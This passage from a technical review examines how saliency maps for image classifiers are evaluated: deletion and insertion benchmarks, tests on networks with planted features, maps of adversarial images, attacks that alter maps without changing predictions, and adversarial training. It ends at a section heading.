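| Deconvolutional network | 0.130 | 0.093 | −0.001 | 83% | 1.00 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.134 | 0.126 | −0.001 | 89% | 0.96 |
| Gradient, absolute values | 0.124 | 0.162 | 0.003 | 72% | 0.47 |
| Gradient, signs kept | 0.107 | 0.106 | −0.010 | 71% | 0.38 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.031 | 77% | 0.49 |
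| Integrated gradients, 16 noise baselines | 0.040 | 0.271 | 0.151 | 90% | 0.30 |

Guided backpropagation locates the object far more often than the plain gradient does, but its map is nearly the same whichever class it is meant to explain. This agrees with the theory of Nie and colleagues and the experiments of Sixt and colleagues. The Hendrycks-Gimpel map is not among the 15 methods.

The plain gradient's class similarity of 0.47 is much better, but it may overstate the method's quality. Kavak and Wachinger compute it with a form of SSIM, which gives low values to unrelated noise, as Binder and colleagues pointed out. In the correlation column, the gradient's value is as close to zero as guided backpropagation's, so there is no sign that its scores track the size of the network's response.

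Kavak and Wachinger replace the deleted pixels with the average colour and, citing Hooker and colleagues, say that this avoids unnatural images. But Hooker and colleagues also retrained the network. Without retraining, the same filler cut their ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%.

### The plain gradient in the newest comparisons

In Kavak and Wachinger's tests on ResNet-50, gradient maps with absolute values beat guided backpropagation on both deletion and insertion, on ImageNet and on two smaller collections of pet and flower images. With the signs kept, the gradient still did better on deletion but did worse on insertion in all three collections. The two methods' overall deletion averages are not comparable, because the gradient's average includes a transformer with much higher (worse) scores, on which they did not run guided backpropagation. This makes the gradient look worse, at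 0.280 with absolute values against 0.171 for guided backpropagation. The best methods in the study did much better than both.

In Zhang and McMillan's tests on VGG-16, only integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had lower deletion areas than the gradient map, but the gradient map's insertion score was less than half of Grad-CAM's. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranked the gradient map last of ten methods on both measures for photographs that a ResNet-101 classified correctly. Its insertion area was 0.466 and its deletion area 0.375, compared with 0.622 and 0.248 for RISE, which scores pixels by hiding random parts of the image. On a second ResNet-101, trained to match images with text, the gradient map was near the bottom but not last. The leading methods in this study search directly for regions that raise the prediction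 when inserted, so the insertion test suits them.

The studies probably disagree about deletion because they remove different things. Zhang and McMillan delete individual pixels, which favors speckled maps. A speckled map's highest scores are scattered across the photograph, and scattered holes do great damage even when they are random. Gu and colleagues divide the photograph into 64 solid regions, which removes most of that advantage. Speckle would also explain the low insertion scores in Zhang and McMillan's study, because scattered pixels on a black background hardly resemble a photograph.

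In these three comparisons, newer methods usually beat the gradient map. None of the comparisons includes a random ranking, so they don't show whether the gradient map would now do better than chance. It did not in Hooker and colleagues' 2018 test.

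## Tests on networks whose features are known

A known-feature test, unlike a deletion test, starts with the training data. The experimenter builds a set of images in which only certain features can predict the label, trains a network on them, confirms that it uses those features, and then checks whether the maps mark them.

### Confirming what the network uses

Planting a feature in the training images doesn't guarantee that the network relies on it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), researchers trained a network to tell dogs from birds in pictures where the background also indicated which animal was shown. The network could classify the pictures accurately from the background alone, so they expected a correct map to mark only the background. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues trained a network on the same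 data and found that it was also accurate from the animal alone. A map that marked the animal might therefore have been right.

Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by weakening the original features. With two classes, they keep each image's label with probability r and flip it otherwise. The expected accuracy of a network that ignores the planted feature is then at most max(r, 1 − r). At r = 0.5 the labels are random, so if they then put a watermark on every image with a positive label, a network that scores well above 50% must be using the watermark. On 200 test images, the chance of reaching 95% by guessing is less than one in 10⁴⁰.

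A network can also use the absence of a feature. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom. The network could classify images from the top edge alone, and a correct map of a negative image would then highlight the top edge, even though the watermark is at the bottom. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues count every region where a planted feature could appear, not just the region altered in that image.

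### Artefacts in bird photographs

They applied this design to pairs of bird species that are hard to tell apart, with 1,000 training photographs per species. The planted artefact was a watermark, blur, brightness change, hue shift or pixel noise, confined to part of the image. Of 100 ResNet-34 networks trained on labels assigned by coin toss, 70 reached more than 95% accuracy. They made maps for these 70 with the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME. LIME hides groups of pixels and fits a simple model to the network's responses.

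Their measure is the share of a map's total absolute score that falls in the region the artefact could occupy. It should be close to 100%, because nothing else predicts the label. No method came consistently close. SHAP did best, averaging 69% for regions that covered an average of 40% of the image, which is also the share random scores would get. The maps often marked a watermark better when it was present than when its absence was the evidence. The artefact's share should also have risen as a network's accuracy rose during training, but it rose clearly only for SHAP with watermarks.

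This measure penalizes speckled maps. Suppose a watermark covers 5% of the image and its pixels score ten times as high as the others. Anyone looking at the map would see the watermark at once, yet its share of the total score is only 0.5/1.45, or 34%. A low share therefore doesn't always mean the map would mislead a viewer.

### Whether large gradients mark what matters

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption behind the gradient map directly: that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction than pixels with smaller ones. They began with ordinary image collections, using a variant of remove-and-retrain called DiffROAR. It keeps only the k% of pixels with the largest gradients in each image, sets the rest to zero and trains a new network. It then does the same with the k% that have the smallest gradients:

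DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means the pixels the map ranks lowest are more useful for classification than those it ranks highest. Shah and colleagues averaged five runs for each setting. They also tested networks with adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it.

| Images | Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
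|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Fully connected | Positive | Positive, and 10 to 30 points higher at k = 10% |
| Fashion MNIST | Fully connected | About zero | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative for k below about 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 (ten broad classes) | ResNet-18 | Negative for k below about 40% | Positive |

The convolutional results are worse than those of Hooker and colleagues, who found the gradient no better than random. The results also varied with the architecture. At k = 20%, three other convolutional networks with ordinary training scored about −5%, 2% and 1%, compared with roughly 15% after adversarial training. Taking the gradient of the loss instead of the logit gave similar results.

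DiffROAR has the same weaknesses as other retraining tests. Shah and colleagues accept that the test can't be conclusive without known features, so they built a dataset that has them.

### BlockMNIST and feature leakage

Each BlockMNIST image consists of two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other, the null block, contains a square pattern of lines unrelated to the label. Their order is random. The trained networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and setting the whole null block to zero left almost every prediction unchanged.

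The gradient maps of a ResNet-18 and a fully connected network highlighted both blocks after ordinary training, but only the digit after adversarial training.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the maps marked the null block because other images had a digit in that position, an effect they call feature leakage. They tested this with a version of the dataset in which the digit is always on top, and the ordinary networks' gradient maps then marked only the digit. They also considered whether the maps contained leftover randomness from the initial weights, but the gradients before and after training were uncorrelated. The leakage also appeared with other pairs of digits and with all ten digits.

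Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, LRP and occlusion all marked the null block, as the plain gradient did. Occlusion hides one patch at a time and records how the output changes, so the network's score probably did depend somewhat on the null block, even though its answer hardly ever did.

The leaking gradient correctly measures sensitivity. Drawing part of a digit in the null block would change the logit, just as moving the ball into empty space would have changed the Breakout network's estimate. But a user who wants to know which part of this image determined the label would wrongly conclude that the square pattern did.

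### Why a one-hidden-layer network leaks

Shah and colleagues prove that leakage can occur in a simplified version of BlockMNIST. In its simplest form, each input has ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, is 1 or −1, and its sign is the label. The other nine are zero.

The network has one hidden layer of ReLUs and unlimited width. An earlier theorem by Chizat and Bach says that if training such a network converges, it reaches a max-margin classifier. This is the network that, for weights of a fixed total size, gets its least certain example right by the widest margin. Up to scale, one such classifier is

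S = ReLU(1 + s) − ReLU(1 − s)

where s is the sum of the first five numbers. To prove this, Shah and colleagues take an arbitrary hidden unit and improve it step by step:

1. Remove its weights on the last five inputs. They never help, and removing them leaves room for larger weights elsewhere.
2. Give its weights on the first five inputs the same sign.
3. Replace any two unequal weights with their average. The unit contributes at least as much as before, and its weights take up less of the fixed total.

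The best unit therefore treats all five positions alike. If the second number is 1, then s = 1 and S = 2. Raising any of the first five numbers by 0.1 raises S to 2.1, so the gradient is 1 for all five and 0 for the rest. The zeros are correct, because those positions never matter, but the gradient doesn't show which of the first five holds the signal. Gradient times input would find it here, because the other numbers are zero. The null block in BlockMNIST isn't blank, so multiplying by the input doesn't remove it from the map.

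The full theorem allows blocks of numbers and a little noise. It proves that at least one max-margin classifier has this gradient, not that all of them do. In experiments, trained networks with 10,000 hidden units also had gradients spread equally over the five positions.

Adversarial training discourages this solution, because shifting each of the five numbers by 0.35 against the label takes s from 1 to −0.75 and flips the prediction. Shah and colleagues conjecture that an adversarially trained network gives each position its own hidden units, which stay off unless that position holds the signal. The gradient would then mark only the position with the signal, as it did in their experiments, but they have not proved that training leads to such a network.

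### Objects pasted onto scenes

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) used more realistic images for its benchmark, BAM. Yang and Kim pasted objects from ten classes onto scenes from ten classes, with 1,000 images for each combination. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene, then confirmed which part of the image each network relied on by removing the object or replacing the scene with grey.

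| Network's task | Accuracy on whole image | Object only | Scene only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object | 91.1% | 93.1% | 9.7% |
| Name the scene | 94.0% | 9.8% | 95.5% |

Guessing would give 10%, so the object matters far more to one network than to the other. Yang and Kim mainly measure how much the object's average score differs between the two networks' maps. Grad-CAM had the largest difference of the saliency methods. The plain gradient had a small one, and SmoothGrad improved on it.

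They also trained ten scene classifiers on images with a dog pasted into one to ten of the scene classes. The more classes have the dog, the less it helps a network identify the scene. Zhou and colleagues object that a network could rely on the scene and ignore the dog even when the dog is a useful clue. Yang and Kim's accuracy measurements largely rule this out. Removing the dog cut accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78% when no other scene had dogs, and from 95% to 93% when all of them did. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog closely tracked this decline in its importance. The guided backpropagation map hardly changed, and the dog's edges stayed visible throughout.

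Two further measures are used to detect false alarms in a single network's maps. In the first, the scene network's map should give a region a lower score when an object covers it than when the scene is visible there. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient met this condition most often. For the second, Yang and Kim adjusted a picture of a dog until adding it to a scene left the logits almost unchanged. Most methods, but not Grad-CAM or the gradient, still gave the region a much higher score with the dog present in more than 80% of images.

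The gradient map's success on this last measure may be partly due to speckle. Random speckle averages to about the same value over a large region with or without a dog, so a map of pure noise could also pass.

### Questions about coloured shapes

CLEVR-XAI produced nearly the opposite ranking. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) used computer-generated pictures of three to ten solid shapes on a plain grey surface. The network receives a picture and a question, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. It correctly answered 98.2% of the 39,761 simple questions, each of which concerns a single object.

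The main measure, mass accuracy, is the share of a map's total score that falls inside a chosen region. The table gives the average share on the target object, the same average for targets larger than 1,000 pixels, and the share on all the objects together.

| Method | Target | Large targets | All objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
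| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Deconvolutional network | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

The ranking was similar on complex questions, which may involve several objects.

The evidence that the network uses only the target is weaker here than in the bird experiments, because Arras and colleagues didn't remove or alter any objects to check. They argue that the blank background carries no information, and that an object's colour appears only on the object itself. Restricting the comparison to questions about colour changed the results little. But they acknowledge that shadows could help with questions about shape. A network may also need to examine the other objects and rule them out to find "the tiny cyan sphere".

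They also used the benchmark itself to choose the best version of each method, so these figures are best cases that a user should not expect to match. Integrated gradients fell from 0.71 to 0.27 with a black baseline. SmoothGrad would have lost at least 0.10 with the noise level and number of copies its inventors recommend.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies add up the scores. Arras and colleagues found that squaring the scores generally gave the best mass accuracy, whereas Zhou and colleagues used absolute values. In the earlier watermark example, squaring raises the watermark's share from 34% to 84%, so the same map would look poor in one study and good in the other.

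Grad-CAM's failure on CLEVR-XAI has more to do with the network. It combines the question with the picture only after the convolutional layers, so their feature maps are the same for every question. Grad-CAM gives each feature map only one weight, which makes it hard to single out one shape among several. Its coarseness also matters because, as Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues point out, a map can't show detail finer than one cell of the layer it comes from. BAM's objects are a third to half the size of the scene, which suits Grad-CAM much better.

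Guided backpropagation's good result is harder to reconcile with the earlier evidence. Arras and colleagues say it contradicts the randomisation tests, remove-and-retrain, and the convergence results of Sixt and colleagues. They suspect that tests which alter the network or the images are too far removed from the prediction being explained, and that convergence may matter only in networks deeper than the 12-layer one they used.

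A simpler explanation is that the studies changed different things. Sixt and colleagues explained two classes for the same image, so every ReLU stayed as it was and only the starting signal differed. In CLEVR-XAI, a new question changes the forward pass, including which ReLUs are on, and guided backpropagation depends on which ones are on. About four-fifths of the score that guided backpropagation gave to objects fell on the right one, so it was doing more than copying the picture. This result doesn't help explain why an ordinary classifier chose "cat" over "dog" for a single photograph.

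The gap between guided backpropagation and the plain gradient also varies. On large targets, the gradient had the higher mass accuracy, 0.82 against 0.76. When Arras and colleagues counted only how many of the top-ranked pixels lay on the target, guided backpropagation was ahead again, 0.63 to 0.55.

### Looking for a cue that nobody suspects

In all these tests, the experimenter knows which feature to look for, but a developer checking a real network usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the developer's situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to test images that the network had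 put in other classes. They treated a network as reliant if more than 85% of these images moved to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for each cue.

Researchers tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. When they knew the cue and examined images that contained it, the maps could reveal reliance on tags and stripes but were less effective for blur. On images without the cue, comparing maps from networks that relied on it with maps from normal networks did not conclusively reveal the reliance. The maps also gave false alarms, indicating reliance on a cue that the network didn't use.

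Maps that fail on images without the cue may still be faithful, because an X-ray with no tag has no tag for a map to mark. To find the problem, a user needs an image that contains the cue and a map for the class the cue predicts, as Adebayo and colleagues advise. That is easy to arrange only for someone who already suspects the tag.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether a dog-breed classifier was ready to use. Participants who were not warned about possible cues could not detect the problem effectively with any of the explanations, including SmoothGrad maps. Even among those who were warned, there was evidence of success only for a method that tests for concepts the user names, and only when the cues were visible. The full title of *Explainer Divergence Scores*, also from 2022, includes the more hopeful claim that some explanations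 "may be effective" for detecting unknown cues.

### When the decisive region is only assumed

Researchers also use mass accuracy on medical images, where nobody has established which region the network uses. In Akter and colleagues' brain-tumour study, an extra training objective raised the share of Grad-CAM's score inside the tumour from 11% to 18%. This rise shows only that the map overlaps more with what radiologists outlined, although a similar rise on CLEVR-XAI would be reasonable evidence of a better map.

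Faithfulness did not consistently improve with the overlap. Across all the scans, insertion improved and deletion got worse, but the reverse was true for meningiomas. These scores also compare two different networks, so some of the changes may reflect how each network reacts to damaged scans rather than the quality of its maps.

The tumour outline may not be a reliable standard for judging the maps, because earlier work showed that the type of tumour in this dataset can be predicted from the surrounding anatomy and the choice of scan slice, without looking at the tumour. For pituitary tumours, both networks were more than 94% accurate, yet less than 6% of the map's score lay inside the tumour. The maps may be poor, or they may correctly show that the networks use something other than the tumour.

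### From artificial data to photographs

Yang and Kim say that success on their benchmark doesn't guarantee correct maps of real photographs, but that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. Whether a failure carries over depends on its cause. Guided backpropagation tends to keep an object's edges regardless of their importance, and this failure should carry over because it also occurs with ordinary photographs. Grad-CAM's failure on CLEVR-XAI is probably weak evidence that it would fail on a photograph of one large animal.

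Feature leakage probably also occurs to some extent with photographs, because it arises when the decisive feature appears in different places in different images, as objects in photographs usually do. The negative DiffROAR scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 are consistent with leakage but don't prove that it is the cause.

Successes carry over less well to real photographs, because these offer several kinds of evidence at once, while a planted feature is often the only useful evidence in its image. Zhou and colleagues studied an intermediate case by flipping fewer labels, so that both the bird and the artefact helped. No single map is then correct. Using Shapley values, the rule for sharing credit on which SHAP is based, they calculated that the artefact should receive at least 1.5 − r of the total score in a perfectly accurate network, which is 70% at r = 0.8 and 50% when no labels are flipped.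 The gradient's scores followed this range for images with a watermark, but not for images without one or for the other artefacts.

They advise developers to train similar networks that are certain to use a known feature, and to check that the maps mark it, before interpreting their own network's maps. This test is more relevant than a published ranking because it uses the developers' own images and architecture. But a method that finds a planted watermark may still miss a faint blur, and developers can only plant the kinds of cue they have thought of.

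## Saliency maps and adversarial images

The experimenter also knows what caused the prediction on an adversarial image, because they altered the image until the network's prediction changed. A saliency map that explained the mistake would mark the alteration, or at least the evidence that led to the wrong prediction. But for the most common kind of alteration, even a mathematically correct map may show a person nothing useful.

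### A small change to every pixel

Many attacks change every pixel by an amount too small to see. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear classifier to explain why such small changes can alter a prediction. If an image has n pixel values, the weights have an average absolute value of m, and the attacker moves every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by εmn.

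A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 numbers. If ε is 0.007 and m is 0.01, each change adds only 0.00007 to the score on average, but together they add about 10.5. In Goodfellow and colleagues' example, an ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, changed an ImageNet network's classification.

A highlighted region is a poor way to display such a cause, because an accurate map of how much each pixel's change contributed would be faint and spread over the whole picture. For a linear classifier, the gradient is just the list of weights, whatever the image, so the original and altered images have identical gradient maps for any given class. These maps correctly show how an attacker could change the score, but not whether anyone has done so. Integrated gradients with the original image as the baseline would divide the rise in the score exactly among the pixels,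 but someone who has only the altered image can't compute it.

Even an exact picture of an adversarial alteration can be hard to interpret. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. For such a classifier, the signs of the weights directly determine the most damaging alteration. This alteration raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, but a person looking at it would not readily connect it with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

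*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many of a deep network's linear pieces, and more of them than a path in a random direction. This contradicts the assumption that the network is linear around the image. The gradient can therefore change along the path, and experiments have to establish whether the change is visible in the saliency map.

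### Maps of altered images

The experimental results conflict. In Nie and colleagues' panda example, the gradient map changed but the guided backpropagation map hardly did. Gu and Tresp used three attack methods on VGG-16 and report that, for every existing saliency method they tried, the maps of the original and altered images looked the same. They concede that this could count as an advantage, since the map still shows where the object is, but argue that a map should change when the network's decision does. Both groups judged these maps by eye.

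Gu and Tresp's enhanced guided backpropagation compares two classes. It makes a map for each, divides each colour channel by its total, subtracts one map from the other and keeps the positive values. In a photograph of a vulture, this map marked the bird's head when an attack failed. When an attack succeeded and the network classified the image as "kite", the map marked the wings. By construction, the maps for the two classes never mark the same value, so a visible difference between them is weak evidence of faithfulness.

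Their other test is more informative. They disturbed the pixels that each method ranked highest in the altered images and measured how often the network returned to the right answer. Disturbing the pixels ranked highest by their own method restored more accuracy than disturbing those ranked highest by the other methods. This suggests that the marked pixels mattered to the mistake, although disturbing them may also have broken up the attacker's carefully tuned pattern.

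The effect on the map also depends on how the image is altered. Kotyan and Vargas (2021), in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, compared attacks that change all pixels slightly with attacks that change a few pixels strongly, using a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Slight changes everywhere made the map more diffuse around the object. Strong changes to a few pixels shifted the map for the wrong class towards those pixels but hardly changed the map for the right class. They show only a handful of images. They also used guided backpropagation, which might highlight a conspicuous pixel whether or not it affected the prediction.

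*SentiNet*, a system for detecting attacks confined to one region of an image, relies on the same contrast. Saliency techniques highlighted the altered regions, but also harmless regions that strongly affected the classification. To identify the attack, the system pastes each highlighted region onto many other images and counts how often the network misclassifies those images.

### Detecting attacks from their maps

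Other researchers have built detectors that use saliency maps, unlike Hendrycks and Gimpel's. In *On Detecting Adversarial Inputs with Entropy of Saliency Maps*, Yap, Xu and Prabhu measured the entropy of gradient maps for ImageNet images. It averaged 15.27 for ordinary images and between 15.46 and 15.51 for attacked ones. They conclude that attacked images have more scattered maps and that entropy can detect these images effectively.

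The difference is at most 1.6%, and they don't report how much the entropy varies between images or how many attacks a threshold would catch. The entropy of a 224 by 224 pixel map can't exceed 15.6, so if their maps were about that size, the maps of ordinary images were already close to the maximum.

In *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) trained a detector on images together with their saliency maps and reported good performance. They reasoned that a network that gives a wrong answer has also relied on the wrong features, so its map will be wrong too. But the detector also receives the image, so its performance alone doesn't show how much the maps contributed.

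In *Detection Defense Against Adversarial Attacks with Saliency Map*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020) use Grad-CAM to find the region that supports the prediction, make a modified image from it, and check whether the network still makes the same prediction. They also add noise to disrupt the attacker's pattern. Much of the evidence of an attack therefore comes from rerunning the network. Detection rates were generally above 80% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

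Contrary to Yap and colleagues, *Model-based Saliency for the Detection of Adversarial Examples* says that gradient maps do not capture the change an attack causes. The positive results contradict this less than they seem to. One is a small difference between averages, another comes from a detector that also received the images, and the third relies on Grad-CAM and a second prediction. None shows that a plain gradient map is enough to identify an individual attacked image. A detector could also succeed by using a faint statistical trace that doesn't help a person understand why the network was wrong.

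### Changing the map but not the prediction

An attacker can also change the map without changing the prediction. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) call an explanation fragile if two images that look the same and get the same label can have substantially different maps. They tested the gradient map, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet images that SqueezeNet, a small network, had classified correctly.

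They limited how far any pixel value could move and searched for the alteration that changed the map most. One version of the search lowered the scores of the highest-ranked pixels, another moved the map's centre as far as possible, and a third concentrated the scores in a region chosen in advance. They compared the original and altered maps by their rank correlation and by how many of the top-ranked pixels stayed at the top. All three saliency methods could give very different maps while the predicted label stayed the same. They warn that a doctor who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy could be misled even if the diagnosis is right.

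The network's confidence can change even when its label doesn't, which might explain some of the difference between the maps. A change in confidence can't explain an example in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018). A ResNet classified both versions of a photograph as a bull mastiff, with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but the gradient maps were remarkably different. The paper tested only a few photographs of this size because the search took a lot of computation.

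In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) went further and chose what the new map would look like. They made a barely visible change to a photograph that kept the network's output approximately constant but made the map display the text "this explanation was manipulated". An attacker with enough access to the network could therefore make a map support almost any explanation of a prediction.

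### The role of curvature

These attacks work because a function's gradient can change while its value stays nearly constant. The Hessian, the table of a function's second derivatives, describes how quickly the gradient changes. Adding up these changes along a path between two images gives the total change in the gradient. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses this to show that limiting the Hessian's size also limits how much an attacker can change the map. If the Hessian's size never exceeds H along a straight path of length d, the gradient can't change by more than H × d.

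In a ReLU network the gradient is constant within each linear piece and jumps at the boundaries, so the formula applies only to a smoothed version of the network. Ghorbani and colleagues designed their alterations on such a version, and the alterations also worked on the original network.

The two-pixel network used in earlier examples has such a boundary where its pixels are equal. Between the images (1.99, 2) and (2.01, 2), its second unit switches off:

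| Image | Logit of class A | Gradient map for class A | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.99, 2) | −1.17 | (2.7, 2.1) | B |
| (2.01, 2) | −1.21 | (0.7, 0.1) | B |

The logit hardly changes, but the first pixel's score goes from slightly larger than the second's to seven times as large. Each map is exactly accurate for small changes to its own image. The map is unstable because the network's sensitivity differs on the two sides of the boundary.

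### Whether an unstable map is wrong

A common reply to the attacks is that an unstable map may faithfully describe an unstable network, and this example supports it. Stability also has little value on its own. A program that returned the same grey square for every image would be perfectly stable, and an edge detector nearly so, although neither uses the network. But the reply helps only a user who wants to know how sensitive the network is at one exact image. Someone who takes the map as the reason for a diagnosis will expect that reason to stay the same after a change that nobody can see.

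Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, try to separate a method's instability from the network's. They argue that two images should count as similar only if the network also treats them as similar. Their definition requires the images to be within a distance ρ of each other and the logits of the predicted class to differ by no more than δ. A method's score is then the average distance between the original map and the maps of similar images:

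OSR(x) = average of ‖map(x) − map(x′)‖ over similar images x′

A lower score means a more stable method. Adding random noise is an unreliable way to produce similar images. In one of their examples, noise of up to 0.05 per value made the network misclassify about half of the images, and noise of up to 0.06 raised this to 85%. They instead train a generative adversarial network for each photograph. This is a pair of networks in which one learns to produce images that the other can't tell from real ones. They add a term to its training objective that depends on the classifier's logits.

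Kiourti and colleagues compared eight saliency methods on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, using a well-trained and a badly trained classifier for each dataset. Older measures of stability ranked the methods differently for the two classifiers, whereas OSR ranked them the same way for both. They take this as evidence that OSR measures the saliency method rather than the quality of the classifier.

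That conclusion doesn't follow, because a method that ignored the classifier would also keep its rank. The definition compares distances between maps, so a method with generally small scores could look stable unless all the maps were first put on the same scale. The requirement that outputs be similar is also loose in practice. They set δ to 5, and a change of 5 in one logit, with the others fixed, would alter the odds between two classes by a factor of about 150. They deliberately chose a high value so that the main requirement in practice was an unchanged prediction, which Ghorbani and colleagues had already required.

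Kiourti and colleagues' results still show a risk in choosing a method for its stability. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity. They measure fidelity by comparing the scores of groups of pixels with the change in output when those pixels are removed. Integrated gradients and gradient times input were less stable but had higher fidelity. They ask whether there is a trade-off between stability and fidelity. SmoothGrad's averaging could produce one by smoothing away real differences in the network's behaviour.

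### Adversarial training and cleaner maps

Adversarial training can make the network itself more stable. For each training image x with label y, the procedure searches for the alteration δ that most increases the loss L, then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss on the altered image:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum of L(x + δ, y; θ) over all δ no larger than ε ]

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues used an early form of adversarial training that gave equal weight to ordinary and altered images. On handwritten digits, it cut a network's error rate on adversarial images from 89.4% to 17.9%. They also noticed that the trained weights looked more localised and easier to interpret.

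Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues reported a similar effect in saliency maps in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019). The gradient maps of adversarially trained networks clearly showed structures from the image, while those of ordinary networks looked like noise. The researchers called this an "unexpected benefit" of robustness.

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, offer an explanation that is exact for a simple linear classifier. It multiplies the image x by a list of weights z, adds up the products, and chooses between two classes by the sign of the total. They define its robustness as the distance from the image to the nearest point where the prediction changes:

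ρ(x) = |x · z| / ‖z‖ = ‖x‖ × |cos(angle between x and z)|

The gradient of this classifier's score is z, so the same formula also measures alignment, which is how well the gradient lines up with the image. For the image (3, 4), a classifier with weights (1, 0) has a robustness of 3. With weights (3, 4), the gradient equals the image and the robustness is 5, the highest possible for this image.

The equality also holds for ReLU networks without biases, if we estimate the distance from the network's local slope and take the gradient of the difference between two logits. It fails for networks with biases, so Etmann and colleagues tested how far the connection holds in practice. They trained 16 networks on handwritten digits and fine-tuned several versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, penalising large gradients of the loss to make the networks more robust.

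More robust networks generally had higher median alignment, although the rise levelled off for digits. Across individual images, robustness and alignment were strongly correlated on digits but not visibly correlated on ImageNet. Robustness may therefore explain why one network's maps look cleaner on average than another's, but we can't use it to predict which of an ImageNet network's maps will look clean. Etmann and colleagues conjecture that the penalty also made their ImageNet networks more linear, which would strengthen the connection between robustness and alignment as robustness rose.

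### Adding feature-map smoothing

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) found that cleaner maps are not necessarily more stable. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an added smoothing block. The block blurs the feature maps near the start of the network, mixes the blurred maps together and adds the result to the originals. They expected it to remove rapid variations in the feature maps that make the gradient unstable.

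The table gives their results for gradient maps on Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a set of ten easily classified ImageNet classes. A higher Gini index means that a map concentrates its scores on fewer pixels. Relative output stability (ROS) compares changes in the map with changes in the logits, and lower is better. The last column is a deletion score that uses the ROAD filler, and higher is better. They calculated the three map measures on 1,000 images per dataset that all three networks classified correctly.

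| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gini | ROS | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST, ordinary | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| Fashion MNIST, adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| Fashion MNIST, with smoothing | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
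| CIFAR-10, with smoothing | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette, ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette, adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette, with smoothing | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training concentrated the maps on fewer pixels and made them change less when the researchers added random noise to the image. But it worsened ROS on all three datasets, so the maps could change a lot while the logits barely changed. Smoothing improved ROS, though by only 0.01 on CIFAR-10, and ROS remained worse than after ordinary training in every case.

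Bhusal and colleagues motivate their approach with a proof about a one-layer network, f(x) = H(w · x). They show that its gradient changes between two images by at most the largest curvature of H, times ‖w‖², times the distance between the images. But the gradient of this network is always a multiple of w, so its pattern stays the same even when its size changes. The proof therefore doesn't cover the changes of pattern that make real maps misleading, and the case for smoothing depends on the experiments.

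### More faithful or only more plausible

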